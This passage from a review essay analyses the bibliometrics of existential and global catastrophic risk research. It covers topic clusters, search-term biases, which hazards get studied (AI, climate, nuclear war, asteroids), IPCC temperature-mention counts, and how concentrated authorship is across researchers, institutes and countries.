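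The sentence about the fall is also ambiguous, because Shackelford and colleagues do not say whether they mean all search results or only the relevant ones. If they mean all results, the fall might have been mostly in irrelevant papers, such as those on collapsing gas clouds, and then there would be no conflict to explain.

Using OpenAlex may have exaggerated the growth shown in the 2025 review, because the search favoured papers with openly available text. Newer papers are more often free to read, so a passing mention of existential risk was probably easier to find in a paper from 2022 than in one from 2008. This bias doesn't explain why TERRA's numbers fell.

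Incomplete assessment is the least likely explanation. Volunteers saw the papers in random order, so the fifth they did not read should not distort the trend in relevant papers, and it cannot affect the count of all search results.

One could test this by counting the relevant papers in TERRA that contain either phrase, year by year. If those papers multiply after 2010 while those with neither phrase decline, the search terms explain most of the difference. Both teams have made their data public, so the test should not take long.

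### The ten clusters

AI is the largest cluster, and climate change is a close second. The table gives typical works from each cluster. Jehn and colleagues do not assign disciplines to the clusters, so the disciplines in the last column are a judgement based on the works they describe.

| Cluster | Typical works | Main disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk; a classification of catastrophes by Avin and colleagues | Philosophy, risk studies |
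| Artificial intelligence | Turchin and Denkenberger's taxonomy of AI catastrophes; Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI | Computer science, philosophy |
| Climate change | Richards and colleagues on how warming could lead to global catastrophe, above all through food shortages | Climate science, security studies |
| Governance | Wiener on why societies neglect unprecedented risks; Reynolds on solar geoengineering and international law | Law, political science |
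| Pandemics | Lynteris on the history of epidemic masks; Morens and colleagues on the origins of COVID-19 | Public health, social science |
| Transhumanism | Persson and Savulescu on using biology to make people more moral | Ethics |
| Reasoning and risk | Yudkowsky on the mental biases that distort judgements of catastrophic risk | Psychology |
| Global resilience and food security | Denkenberger and Pearce on the cost-effectiveness of foods for use after a catastrophe | Engineering, food science |
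| Risk management and mitigation | Mignan and Wang on how one disaster sets off others; Acemoglu and Lensman on regulating transformative technologies | Management, economics |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | A survey of coming issues in bioengineering by Kemp and colleagues | Life sciences |

The cluster names only roughly describe what the clusters contain. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, is the most common subject in the Governance cluster, but it also appears under climate change and in Foundations. The three works that Jehn and colleagues consider the most prominent in the field are each in a different cluster. Bostrom's 2002 paper is in Foundations, the 2008 definition of global catastrophic risk is in Governance, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is in the cluster on food.

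### Foundations

Most papers in the Foundations cluster cover existential risk as a whole rather than a single hazard, much like the works on Baum's 2011 list. Some propose ways to classify catastrophes. Avin and colleagues classify them by which critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why efforts to prevent or limit it might fail. Under this scheme, a volcanic winter and a nuclear winter have much in common, but TERRA's tags separate them because their causes differ.

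Other foundational papers are about method. Ćirković and Baum each discuss why the geological record is an uncertain guide to the danger from asteroids and super-eruptions. Two papers, one by Tonn and Stiefel and one by Beard and colleagues, compare ways of estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe. According to Jehn and colleagues, both conclude that some methods are clearly better than others and that researchers in the field often rely on the flawed ones.

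The cluster also contains much of the debate about what weight to give the distant future. In 2003 Bostrom argued that delaying the settlement of space would mean far fewer human lives over the lifetime of the universe, but that reaching that stage safely was more important than reaching it soon. Baum later pointed out that concern for people alive now and in the near future is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophes, though a few make sense only to someone who gives weight to the far future.

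This general work can produce specific scenarios. In a 2013 paper, Baum and colleagues imagine a world that cools itself by regularly spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic caused society to collapse, the spraying would stop and temperatures would rise rapidly, so the survivors would face a second catastrophe soon after the first. Specialists in a single hazard might easily overlook such a combination.

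### Global resilience and food security

The food cluster is much more practical and has a clear starting point in two papers from 2015. Denkenberger and Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of a wide range of foods for use after a catastrophe, and Baum and colleagues set out ways to make the food supply more resilient. According to Jehn and colleagues, most of the cluster's later papers build on one or both.

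Two kinds of disaster concern these researchers most. In an "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario", particles from a volcanic eruption or from cities burning after a nuclear war block sunlight and cool the planet. In a "global catastrophic infrastructure loss", an event such as a large geomagnetic storm disables electricity grids around the world. Both would reduce harvests, the first by harming crops and the second by cutting off the industry that modern farming depends on.

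Researchers in the cluster have studied whether people could then eat protein made by microbes, food synthesised from chemicals, or material extracted from leaves, and whether such diets would be nutritious enough and what they would cost. Boyd and Wilson, who work on New Zealand, examine which islands are most likely to survive a long loss of sunlight. Others study the hazards themselves. Mani and colleagues, for example, argue that even fairly small volcanic eruptions could have catastrophic effects.

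A small group of authors wrote most of the cluster's papers. This probably makes the cluster look more unified, since researchers tend to cite the same works from one paper to the next. Bibliographic coupling gives the same result whether several teams cite the same sources or one team reuses its reference list across papers.

### Pandemics: the terms in passing

The pandemic cluster is mostly about how governments and societies handle disease. One paper traces masks back to a plague outbreak in Manchuria in 1910 and 1911. Others cover false news about COVID-19 or whether a large threat makes people more willing to accept authority. In a study of the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Abraham argues that people overestimated the danger but can still learn from the international response. Only a few papers, such as one by Rietveld and colleagues on the lessons of COVID-19 for governing catastrophic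 risk, use the field's terms as existential-risk researchers do.

Some of the most relevant work on biological catastrophe is outside the pandemic cluster. The 2017 paper that introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" is in the Foundations cluster, and three papers that welcomed the term had no recorded links to the rest of the dataset. Using the size of the pandemic cluster to measure research on civilisation-threatening pandemics would therefore include many irrelevant papers and miss several relevant ones.

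Jehn and colleagues found a similar problem in the biotechnology cluster, where papers seldom explicitly connect new biological techniques to catastrophic risk. Even in the climate cluster, only two documents discussed what an existential risk from climate change would be. One of them, by Xu and Ramanathan, classifies warming of more than 3°C as catastrophic and puts warming of more than 5°C in a category beyond that.

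### How the clusters are linked

Bostrom and Cirkovic argued in 2008 that people should study very different catastrophes together. The links between clusters show how much researchers on different hazards use the same sources. The Foundations cluster has its strongest links with AI and climate change. Jehn and colleagues suggest that many early scholars in the field were especially interested in AI and cited work on it in their general papers. That may explain the link with AI, but it doesn't explain the equally notable link with climate change.

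Cluster size could account for much of both. The review adds up the coupling strength between all the documents in two clusters, so large clusters tend to have strong links. Suppose Foundations has a total link strength of 40 with a cluster of 200 documents and 10 with a cluster of 50. The first link is four times as strong, but the average per document is 0.2 in both clusters. AI and climate change are the two largest clusters, so they might have the strongest links to Foundations even if their authors used the foundational works no more than other authors did. Dividing each link by the sizes of the two clusters would show whether these links are unusually strong for clusters of their size.

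The food cluster is more informative because it has strong links with Foundations despite being smaller. Jehn and colleagues explain that the foundational works directly inspired it. The other small clusters each share more references with some other cluster than with Foundations. Jehn and colleagues also found that authors in many disciplines take up the idea of a global catastrophe only as a point for discussion. These authors probably cite the foundational works mainly for a definition, so the citations they share are a fairly weak sign that they have read one another.

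The climate change cluster has the most even links with all the other clusters, and Jehn and colleagues call it "a kind of connective tissue" between the field and wider research on risk. But they later write that it mostly represents catastrophic-risk researchers thinking about climate change, rather than climate researchers thinking about catastrophic risk. If so, the cluster may connect the field's own branches better than it connects the field to climate science.

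All the clusters share at least some references, though sometimes very few. This overlap is weaker evidence of unity than it appears, because the team had already removed every document that shared no references with the main group.

### Disciplines and neighbouring literatures

Jehn and colleagues name economics, climate modelling, agriculture, psychology and philosophy among the disciplines that the field touches. Law, engineering, computer science and public health clearly belong on the list too. The review doesn't count documents by discipline, so it shows the range of disciplines involved but not which one contributes the most.

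The 2025 review also lists relevant work that is largely missing from the dataset. The gap is striking for research on the collapse of past societies, since permanent global collapse is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. Brozović's long review of research on societal collapse mentions global catastrophic risk only in a side note. Jehn and colleagues think the field should make more use of Seshat, a database that historians and social scientists built for the quantitative study of past societies. They also found no document that explicitly examined war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have studied such wars for decades.

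Their other examples include research at the University of Helsinki on worldwide shocks to food production, which closely resembles work in the food cluster, and the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. They also suggest the study of habitable planets. Estimates of how long planets like Earth stay habitable, and of which disasters usually strike them, might one day help quantify some of the risks to humanity.

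This list is better evidence that these neighbouring researchers don't use the field's vocabulary than that the field doesn't read them. The dataset leaves out any work that uses neither search phrase, even if half the papers in the dataset cite it. Weitzman's paper, for example, could be missing from the search results and still be a standard reference in the climate cluster. To find out which literatures the field ignores, someone would have to count the works that the 1,105 documents cite.

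### Does the field need its own journal?

*Futures* and *AI & Society* are prominent journals in the dataset as a whole, but according to Jehn and colleagues, *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning and risk.

"Only" is a little too strong, because the review's section on reasoning and risk discusses a *Futures* paper about the Human Brain Project, and its section on governance discusses an *AI & Society* paper proposing a universal peace treaty. Presumably the breakdown by cluster shows just the most common journals in each. The general pattern is still believable, and for *Futures* it is an old one, since that journal also supplied the most items on Baum's 2011 list of general works.

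Jehn and colleagues argue that the lack of a shared journal makes research hard to find and keeps the field's branches apart. They consider *Futures* the closest the field has to such a journal, but object that it is too broad, that much of it is behind a paywall, and that many scientists dislike its publisher, Elsevier. They would prefer a "diamond" open-access journal, which charges neither readers nor authors. The field's few conferences do not make up for the lack of a shared journal, because nearly all of them take place in Britain or the United States.

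They concede that the field may still be too small for its own journal, and that an interdisciplinary field might do better to publish in other fields' journals and so build connections with those fields. If a new journal attracted a tenth of the 150 or so documents that now appear each year, it would publish only about 15 papers annually, and some of the 150 mention the subject only in passing.

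The second objection seems even stronger, because the review concludes that the field is partly isolated from other research communities. A specialist journal would bring the clusters closer together, but a scholar of nuclear strategy or ancient history would have little reason to read it. Jehn and colleagues published their paper in a special issue of *Earth System Dynamics* on the resilience of the Earth, where climate scientists were more likely to see it.

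As cheaper options, the 2025 review suggests a curated section for the field on a preprint server, where authors post papers before formal publication, and services such as The Unjournal that arrange public reviews outside the journal system. Occasional special issues, like the one on human extinction in *Futures* in 2009, might also help.

### The most cited works

A referee told Jehn and colleagues that it was more relevant to know which writings had been influential than who had published the most. The published review measures influence by citation counts and OpenAlex's relevance score. Three works stand out on both: Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and *The Precipice*. On this basis, the review names Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković as the field's most influential researchers. It adds that Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, *Superintelligence*, has more citations than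 any of the three works.

The relevance score adds little to the citation counts. Jehn and colleagues used it to find documents that mention the search terms often, so the works that introduced those terms were bound to score highly. The search also excluded some obvious candidates, such as Sagan's warnings about nuclear winter, which the referee had suggested, because Sagan wrote before either search term was in use.

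Ranking researchers by number of papers gives different names, with Baum and Denkenberger at the top. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, a ranking based on TERRA's data, also puts Baum first, so his position does not depend on OpenAlex or on how the 2025 review formed its clusters.

Publication counts and citation counts rank researchers differently because they favor different kinds of work. A book that took years to write counts as one publication, the same as a four-page comment, but it can collect thousands of citations from many fields. A paper that defines a term attracts citations even from people who use only the definition. A detailed study of microbial protein may interest only a few dozen specialists, even if it would be far more useful in a famine. Researchers who produce many such studies will rank high by number of papers and much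 lower by citations.

Citations can also be counted toward the wrong people. Ćirković ranks among the three most influential researchers largely because of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Ćirković and Bostrom edited and many others contributed chapters to. If someone cites the whole book for its chapter on asteroids, the citation counts toward the editors' totals and not the chapter author's.

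## Which hazards the literature studies most

AI is the largest subject in the 2025 review, but nuclear war is the usual subject when United Nations documents mention existential risks. Both findings can be true because they come from counting different things in different texts. Other researchers have counted volunteers' tags, published lists of hazards, or the temperatures mentioned in climate reports.

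### Papers, tags and mentions

Jehn and colleagues found that about a quarter of the documents published in a typical year concern AI, with climate change a close second. The ten clusters gained a little over 150 documents in 2023, so a quarter would be about 38.

Most documents in the AI cluster are about existential risk, but a substantial minority deal with nearer-term harms, such as malfunctions, or with the moral status of digital minds. A few argue that people exaggerate the danger. Nearly every other cluster also includes some discussion of AI. Several pandemic papers cover AI tools in public health, for example, and when papers on reasoning and risk deal with a specific hazard, it is mostly AI or another technology. Each document belongs to only one cluster, so the AI cluster's quarter of the documents excludes these. More than a quarter of all documents therefore discuss AI, but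 the share mainly about AI as a threat to humanity may well be under a quarter.

The search terms also bias the results towards AI, because people who study AI use the phrase "existential risk" more often than people who study environmental risks do.

TERRA's count by class of risk comes from a broader search and from people's judgement of each abstract. Shackelford and colleagues charted the number of papers that at least one volunteer had assigned to each class by August 2018, but they give no figures for the classes in their text. Exact figures would still be difficult to compare directly with the 2025 review. A paper can have several tags, so the classes can add up to more than the number of papers, and counting a tag that only one volunteer assigned probably inflates the classes with the vaguest boundaries.

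For the United Nations figure, Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online document collection, for discussions of existential risks. Of the 97 mentions they counted, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. The other 30 concerned all other hazards and existential risk as a general category.

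A total of 97 is tiny for a collection that must hold thousands of documents on nuclear weapons and climate change. Boyd and Wilson evidently counted only passages that present a hazard as a threat to humanity's survival. Such a count depends heavily on the choice of search phrases. According to Jehn and colleagues, Boyd and Wilson's paper highlights many names for the subject, including "ultimate harm", "extinction hazard" and "annihilation of humanity". If Boyd and Wilson searched for phrases like these, they would easily have found speeches about nuclear weapons, but could have missed a sober report on how a volcanic eruption might cause worldwide famine. Repetition could also affect the count, because a committee that puts the same sentence about nuclear war into a resolution every year adds a mention each time, without necessarily giving the subject more thought.

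The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, commissioned the review *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). Its appendix on "literature presence" lists how many documents two catalogues returned for each of the field's main terms.

| Catalogue | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" |
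|---|---|---|
| Scopus | 455 | 131 |
| Web of Science | 244 | 76 |

Sundaram and Mani call this a crude analysis and break the results down by discipline, not by hazard. The social sciences supplied the most documents in both Scopus searches. Together, the searches found at most 586 documents, about a sixth of the 3,437 that Jehn and colleagues found in OpenAlex with the same two phrases. The OpenAlex search included available full texts, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A quarter of the OpenAlex set, which includes passing mentions, would therefore be a different finding from a quarter of the 586 papers that discuss existential risk in their abstracts.

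Sundaram and Mani instead identified the main hazards from the programmes of research institutions devoted to existential risk. The prominent areas were AI, biological risk and biotechnology, natural hazards, nuclear risk, climate and biodiversity, and global justice. Nuclear risk is therefore a recognised part of the field's work, even though it has no cluster in the 2025 review.

### The hazards on published lists

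Another approach is to count how often authors list a hazard among the main threats. Jehn and colleagues report that a 2023 literature review by Sepasspour found the most commonly listed hazards were, in alphabetical order, AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, near-Earth objects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions.

The table compares Sepasspour's findings with three individual lists. One is from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and another is from a 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues on classifying catastrophes. The third is from RAND, an American research organisation, which assessed global catastrophic risks after the United States passed a law on the subject in 2022.

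| Hazard | Sepasspour | Ord | Avin and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a weapon | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Volcanic eruptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biotechnology | Yes | Under pandemics | Yes, as engineered pathogens | Under pandemics |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Only if geoengineering suddenly stops | Yes, if sudden and severe |
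| Ecological collapse | Yes | Yes, as environmental damage | Yes | No |

Five hazards appear in every column, but only AI and pandemics have their own clusters in the 2025 review. Most of the work on volcanic eruptions is in the food cluster, and asteroids and nuclear war have no cluster. Lists are better evidence of what researchers consider dangerous than of what they study, because an author can add a hazard to a list in one word, whereas a cluster requires a group of people who keep writing about the subject and citing the same sources.

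Lists of hazards are also easy to extend. Ord includes stellar explosions and global authoritarianism, and a 2024 study by Dal Prá and colleagues identified 15 possible catastrophes. *What could go wrong?*, a post that compares such lists, calls one by Tähtinen and colleagues, which ranges from local floods to super-eruptions, the most extensive its author knows of. Karin Kuhlemann instead traces many global catastrophes to a single cause, overpopulation. The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how finely its author divides them, and so does each hazard's share of the literature. For instance, combining the pandemic and biotechnology clusters would give biological risks a larger share without any new papers.

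### Why nuclear war has no cluster

Research on nuclear war became a distinct subject in 1945, more than half a century before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". Nuclear war researchers did not need the new vocabulary and already had their own standard works to cite, which Jehn and colleagues give as the likely reason so little of this research appears in their data. The recent studies they missed include a 2019 simulation of the climate after a nuclear war, by Coupe and colleagues, and a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues that used the results to estimate the effects on food.

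Such a study could be missing from the map because it uses neither search phrase, shares no references with the main group, or has too few similar papers to form a cluster.

A few papers on nuclear war overcame the first two obstacles. Scouras argued in 2019 that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk, but stressed how uncertain its effects are. Futter and colleagues argued that COVID-19 had shown that global catastrophes are a real possibility, and that governments should put far more resources into preventing nuclear war. Pearce and Denkenberger calculated that no country needs more than 100 nuclear weapons for deterrence. Jehn and colleagues describe these papers among the smaller themes in their data.

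The search seems to have removed more of the nuclear literature than the missing links did. The team checked the unconnected documents by hand, and none of the relevant works it described was mainly about nuclear war. If many nuclear papers had used the field's terms but cited different sources, some should have appeared among those documents. However, the team reported only a selection of what it found, so it may have left some nuclear studies out.

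Age alone can't explain the gap, because climate change is also an old subject and has the second-largest cluster. Jehn and colleagues remark on this contrast but don't explain it. One possible reason is the size of climate research. If there were 200,000 papers on climate change and one in a thousand used the phrase "existential risk", that would give 200 documents. If there were 5,000 papers on nuclear war and one in a hundred used it, that would give only 50, despite the rate being ten times higher. Climate researchers also apply "existential risk" to threatened communities and countries, which brings in papers that are not about a global catastrophe.

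Nuclear war gets more attention in the field than the map shows. Many papers in the food cluster cite it as a reason to study how to feed people without sunlight, but they count as research on food, not on nuclear war.

Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are missing too. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers have lost interest in asteroids because a large impact is unlikely in the near future and would have effects similar to those of a super-eruption or a nuclear winter. This is plausible, but it may be enough to say, more simply, that asteroid researchers also have an established field with its own terms. Jehn and colleagues offer much the same explanation for ecosystem collapse, though a few papers on planetary boundaries (proposed limits to how far people can safely alter the Earth's natural systems) come close to the subject.

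### The dispute over AI's share

In the first submitted version of their review, Jehn and colleagues wrote that AI's dominance was probably due to the field having "started out with a focus on risks from advanced AI". A referee called this potentially misleading. The referee agreed that concern about AI had helped give rise to the modern field, but traced its longer history mainly to nuclear weapons. The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* has only one chapter on AI and much more on natural and nuclear risks, and Bostrom's 2002 paper has only one paragraph on AI. The referee thought that the focus on AI came later, after people had studied the subject more, and was very unlikely to change.

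The disagreement affects how to interpret AI's quarter of the literature. If AI has a large share because a few founders happened to be interested in it, the share may be a historical accident that the field should correct. If researchers turned to AI after comparing the hazards, the share is at least some evidence of what informed people consider important. Both explanations could be true, for different researchers.

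Jehn and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In the published version, they trace the field to fears of nuclear war and acknowledge that the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing. But they maintain that much of the early work under the new names gave major attention to AI, and that this "has intensified over time".

The referee slightly understates AI's place in the 2002 paper. Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, and he includes another short entry on flawed superintelligence among the futures in which intelligent life survives but achieves little of its potential. Both are small parts of a long list, though. The review's figures also support the referee on the early years, since conceptual and governance work, not AI, dominated the decade to 2010.

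The same figures give little support to the claim that the focus has intensified. Jehn and colleagues write that the clusters' proportions have stayed fairly similar since 2010, and that AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's documents. AI papers have increased steeply, but so have papers on most other subjects. A stronger focus might show up in work outside academic journals, which these data largely miss, or in papers published since the team downloaded its data in July 2024.

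Counting chapters and paragraphs can't fully settle what the founders cared about most either. Someone who believed that AI was the greatest danger might still have edited a balanced book, because in 2008 more experts were ready to write about other hazards. Letters, grant applications and conference programmes from those years would be better evidence.

### Counting degrees of warming

The choice of text matters just as much in studies of a single hazard. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) examined how much attention climate research gives to different amounts of warming. They used a program to count every temperature written as "X °C" in six reports published between 2013 and 2019 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. They then compared the counts with a 2015 estimate by the economists Gernot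 Wagner and Martin Weitzman of how likely each level of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Less than 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C. Governments had requested one of the six reports specifically on that level of warming, but 1.5°C remained overrepresented when the team excluded that report. The mismatch was smaller at 550 parts per million, the concentration the team expected if governments carried out all their stated policies. The concentration at the time was just over 410 parts per million.

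Jehn and colleagues checked every mention of temperatures from 5°C to 10°C for the 2021 study and found that many did not refer to a change in global average temperature. The share that did ranged from none at 10°C to 57% at 7°C. One long report on climate impacts mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the best temperature for salmon. The raw count therefore overstates the attention given to extreme warming. The team also found a very similar pattern in Web of Science and Google Scholar, but those searches returned too many false hits to give reliable figures.

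A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covered the IPCC's reports from the first assessment onwards. The first four assessments gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth and sixth concentrated much more on warming below 2°C, and only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the sixth were above that level. The team considered this worrying because warming of more than 2°C was the more likely outcome.

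There were about 11,000 mentions this time, too many to check individually, so the team read a sample of 60 for each temperature. About 70% to 90% of the mentions of temperatures up to 4°C referred to global average warming, compared with only 10% to 40% of those above 4°C. Raw counts therefore overstate the share of mentions that are about warming above 4°C. Suppose a report has 100 mentions of temperatures up to 4°C, of which 80% genuinely refer to global average warming, and 10 mentions of higher temperatures, of which 25% do. The higher temperatures make up 9% of all mentions but only 3% of the genuine ones.

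Even an accurate count of temperature mentions might not measure research on severe warming. Climate scientists often name an emissions scenario instead of a temperature. One widely used scenario, RCP8.5, implies a little over 4°C of warming by 2100, so a chart of crop yields under RCP8.5 is about severe warming even if no temperature appears on it. Conversely, a chapter on how to meet the Paris Agreement's targets may mention 1.5°C repeatedly without examining what a world at 1.5°C would be like. Much of the shift since 2015 could reflect the adoption of those targets rather than a decline in research on the effects of higher warming.

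Jehn and colleagues acknowledged in the 2021 study that mentions are an imperfect measure of the amount of research, and they presented the results as a starting point for discussion. They also pointed out that the IPCC had found few quantitative estimates of the total impact of warming above 3°C. The IPCC's finding is better evidence of a gap than the word count, because it concerns what researchers have studied rather than how often they mention a temperature.

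How much research each level of warming receives should depend on its severity as well as its probability. The damage from 6°C of warming would probably be far more than twice the damage from 3°C, which is a reason to give it more attention than its probability alone would suggest. However, if the estimated chance of 6°C falls as countries cut emissions, the apparent gap will shrink even without new research. The 2021 figures depend on one estimate from 2015, as the team noted.

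### From few papers to neglect

Boyd and Wilson concluded from their UN count that hazards other than nuclear war receive inadequate attention. Jehn and colleagues describe ecosystem collapse as surprisingly under-researched as a global catastrophic risk. Both may be right, but to judge this from a low count, one also has to know how likely and how harmful the hazard is, whether more research would reduce the danger, and what people outside the counted literature are already doing.

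Counting papers from outside the field can change which hazard looks more neglected. Suppose existential-risk researchers have written 40 papers about one hazard, which nobody else studies, and five about another, on which outside specialists have written 2,000. The second hazard looks eight times as neglected in the field's own papers, but it has about fifty times as much research overall.

Nuclear war resembles the second hazard. Beard and Bronson write in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* that the existential risks from nuclear weapons have attracted significant academic, political and public attention. The missing cluster is therefore poor evidence that people neglect nuclear war in general, and better evidence that two groups of researchers lack contact, which may leave particular questions unanswered. For example, specialists in deterrence have little reason to ask whether the survivors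 of a nuclear war could rebuild industry, and specialists in recovery may know little about which targets the combatants would choose.

With asteroids, researchers also disagree about the size of the risk. Baum (2023) argues in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that near-Earth objects, natural pandemics and space weather could all be large risks, and that more research is needed to find out how large. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rates the existential potential of asteroids, volcanic eruptions and space weather as low. The two positions are compatible if these hazards could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to cause extinction. Baum treats the relative importance of extinction and lesser catastrophes, such as the collapse of civilisation, as an important uncertainty. Someone who worries about any disaster that kills tens of millions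 might therefore want more papers on asteroids than someone who cares mainly about extinction.

Asteroids also show that a hazard can receive few mentions and still have people working on it. Nuclear war accounted for more than two thirds of the mentions Boyd and Wilson counted, yet they cite existing efforts against near-Earth objects as a model for what the UN should do about AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-eruptions. The World Academy of Art and Science makes a similar point in its summary of a Global Challenges Foundation report. Countries have coordinated their response to asteroid threats, it notes, but have no comparable arrangements for tipping points in the Earth's natural systems, which are a higher risk according to the report. Astronomers can find an asteroid and calculate its path years in advance, so research leads fairly directly to action, and a survey telescope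 may reduce the danger more than many papers on the ethics of extinction.

The case that ecosystem collapse is neglected is stronger, and it does not rest only on the missing cluster. Ecologists have produced a vast literature on the loss of species and habitats, but there may be little research on whether such losses could cause a global catastrophe and how people would cope if they did. The lack of international arrangements for tipping points suggests that governments also have a gap to fill. More papers would help with the research gap but might do little to bring about such arrangements.

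AI's large share of the literature doesn't show that the subject gets too much attention. Jehn and colleagues say they are not arguing for less research on it. Several papers in their AI cluster do argue for shifting attention to other dangers, such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons, but they base this on doubts about how dangerous AI is, not on the number of papers about it. By contrast, *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) emphasises AI and climate change as key factors in possible global catastrophes, drawing on a literature review, a survey of experts and consultations. Its conclusion is relevant evidence, but it isn't entirely independent of the paper counts, because AI and climate change are also the hazards that readers of the literature will encounter most often.

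Counting papers by hazard also undervalues work that helps with several hazards, such as research on growing food without sunlight. Someone deciding what to fund would do better to list the open questions about each catastrophe, including those shared by several catastrophes, and then search the specialist literature for answers. For ecosystem collapse, that could mean checking how many ecological studies consider losses severe enough to threaten the world's food supply. Finding few such studies would be much better evidence of neglect than the absence of a cluster.

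## Authors, research centres, countries and gender

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), and David Denkenberger, of ALLFED, have the most documents in the 2025 review's dataset. Baum is the dominant author in the Foundations cluster, and many of the other leading authors belong to the food security cluster. Jehn and colleagues conclude that a small group of authors wrote many of the field's articles.

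The apparent size of that subset depends on where one draws the field's boundary. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, which Jehn compiled in 2023 from TERRA's much broader bibliography, also starts with Baum and Denkenberger, followed by Joshua Pearce of ALLFED and Nick Bostrom. A reader who checked the figures put Bostrom's total at 15 papers and that of Émile Torres, in sixth place, at 12. If these totals are right, the 22 people from fourth to 25th place have at most 270 papers between them, about a tenth of the bibliography, and fewer if joint papers count only once. TERRA hardly suggests that a handful of people write most of the literature, although it makes its leading authors look less dominant than they are because it contains many doubtful papers by people outside the field.

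The reader thought both totals were wrong. Jehn replied that TERRA misses some publications and that volunteers had presumably judged others irrelevant. TERRA had only one paper by Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, apparently because its search terms had missed the rest.

### Measuring concentration

Jehn and colleagues compared the number of different authors in each cluster with the number of documents to see where a few people dominate. A small group published most of the documents in each of the foundations and food security clusters, but not in the other clusters.

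The ratio also depends on how many people usually sign a paper, as two invented clusters show.

| | Philosophy cluster | Food cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 50 | 50 |
| Authors on each paper | 1 | 5 |
| Different authors | 50 | 60 |
| Authors ÷ papers | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average papers per author | 1.0 | 4.2 |

The philosophy cluster has the lower ratio of authors to papers, although no author in it has written more than one paper. Philosophers often write alone, so a low ratio in Foundations is weaker evidence of concentration than a low ratio in food security, where teams are common. Jehn and colleagues also counted documents per author, which avoids this problem, and report the same pattern.

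The contrast with the other clusters is probably overstated. Many papers on pandemics, for example, mention existential risk only in passing, and their authors may never use the phrase again, but each author still adds a new name to the count. If the dataset contained only people who work on global catastrophes, more clusters might depend on a few regular authors.

Some concentration of authorship is normal in any field. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that, among chemists and physicists, the number of people with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². In a field that follows this rule, about 60% of authors have a single paper. If no author has more than 50 papers, the 5% with ten or more account for about 37% of all authorships. A claim that existential-risk research is unusually concentrated would need evidence that it departs from this pattern.

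A comparison with another young field, such as degrowth, would be better still. John-Oliver Engler worked on reviews of both subjects, but the 2025 review compares only how their topics spread. For now, the best comparison is with the field's own past. Bostrom, Bruce Tonn and John Leslie wrote more than a quarter of the works on Baum's 2011 list. Three people would need to have written more than 90 documents each to have the same share of the 2025 review's 1,105. Authorship has almost certainly become less concentrated as the field has grown, although the 2011 list covered only general works.

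### Finding the research centres

Jehn and colleagues name four organisations where many of the most prolific authors work or used to work: ALLFED, GCRI, CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had to rely on their own knowledge of where people worked, because OpenAlex mainly records universities and does not divide them into institutes. A paper from the Future of Humanity Institute therefore looks the same as one from any other part of Oxford. ALLFED and GCRI are independent, but their researchers who also have a university post may be listed only under the university.

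This is good enough to identify the main centres but not to calculate their share of the literature. The 2023 ranking, for which Jehn looked up affiliations by hand, gives a rough idea of that share. Four of the 25 researchers were at ALLFED, three at the Future of Humanity Institute, one at GCRI and one at CSER, which Torres had left. The other 16 included an astronomer in Belgrade, a mathematician in Gothenburg and several American atmospheric scientists. The centres were most prominent at the top of the ranking, with four of the first five names.

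The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, less than three months before Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data, so their counts describe a field that still had all four centres. ALLFED has since had to cut a large part of its programmes. Seven of the nine ranked researchers from the four centres worked at one of these two organisations, so a new count in a few years could look quite different. The food cluster seems especially vulnerable because so few people write most of its papers.

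The loss of the Oxford institute might barely show in OpenAlex, because papers already in press will keep appearing and former members who stay at the university will still count as Oxford authors. Tracking the effect would require using old staff lists to trace what each person published afterwards.

### Countries

American and British authors account for around 60% of publications in the 2025 review. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, but few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

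Sundaram and Mani found a similar pattern in Scopus.

| Authors' location | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% |
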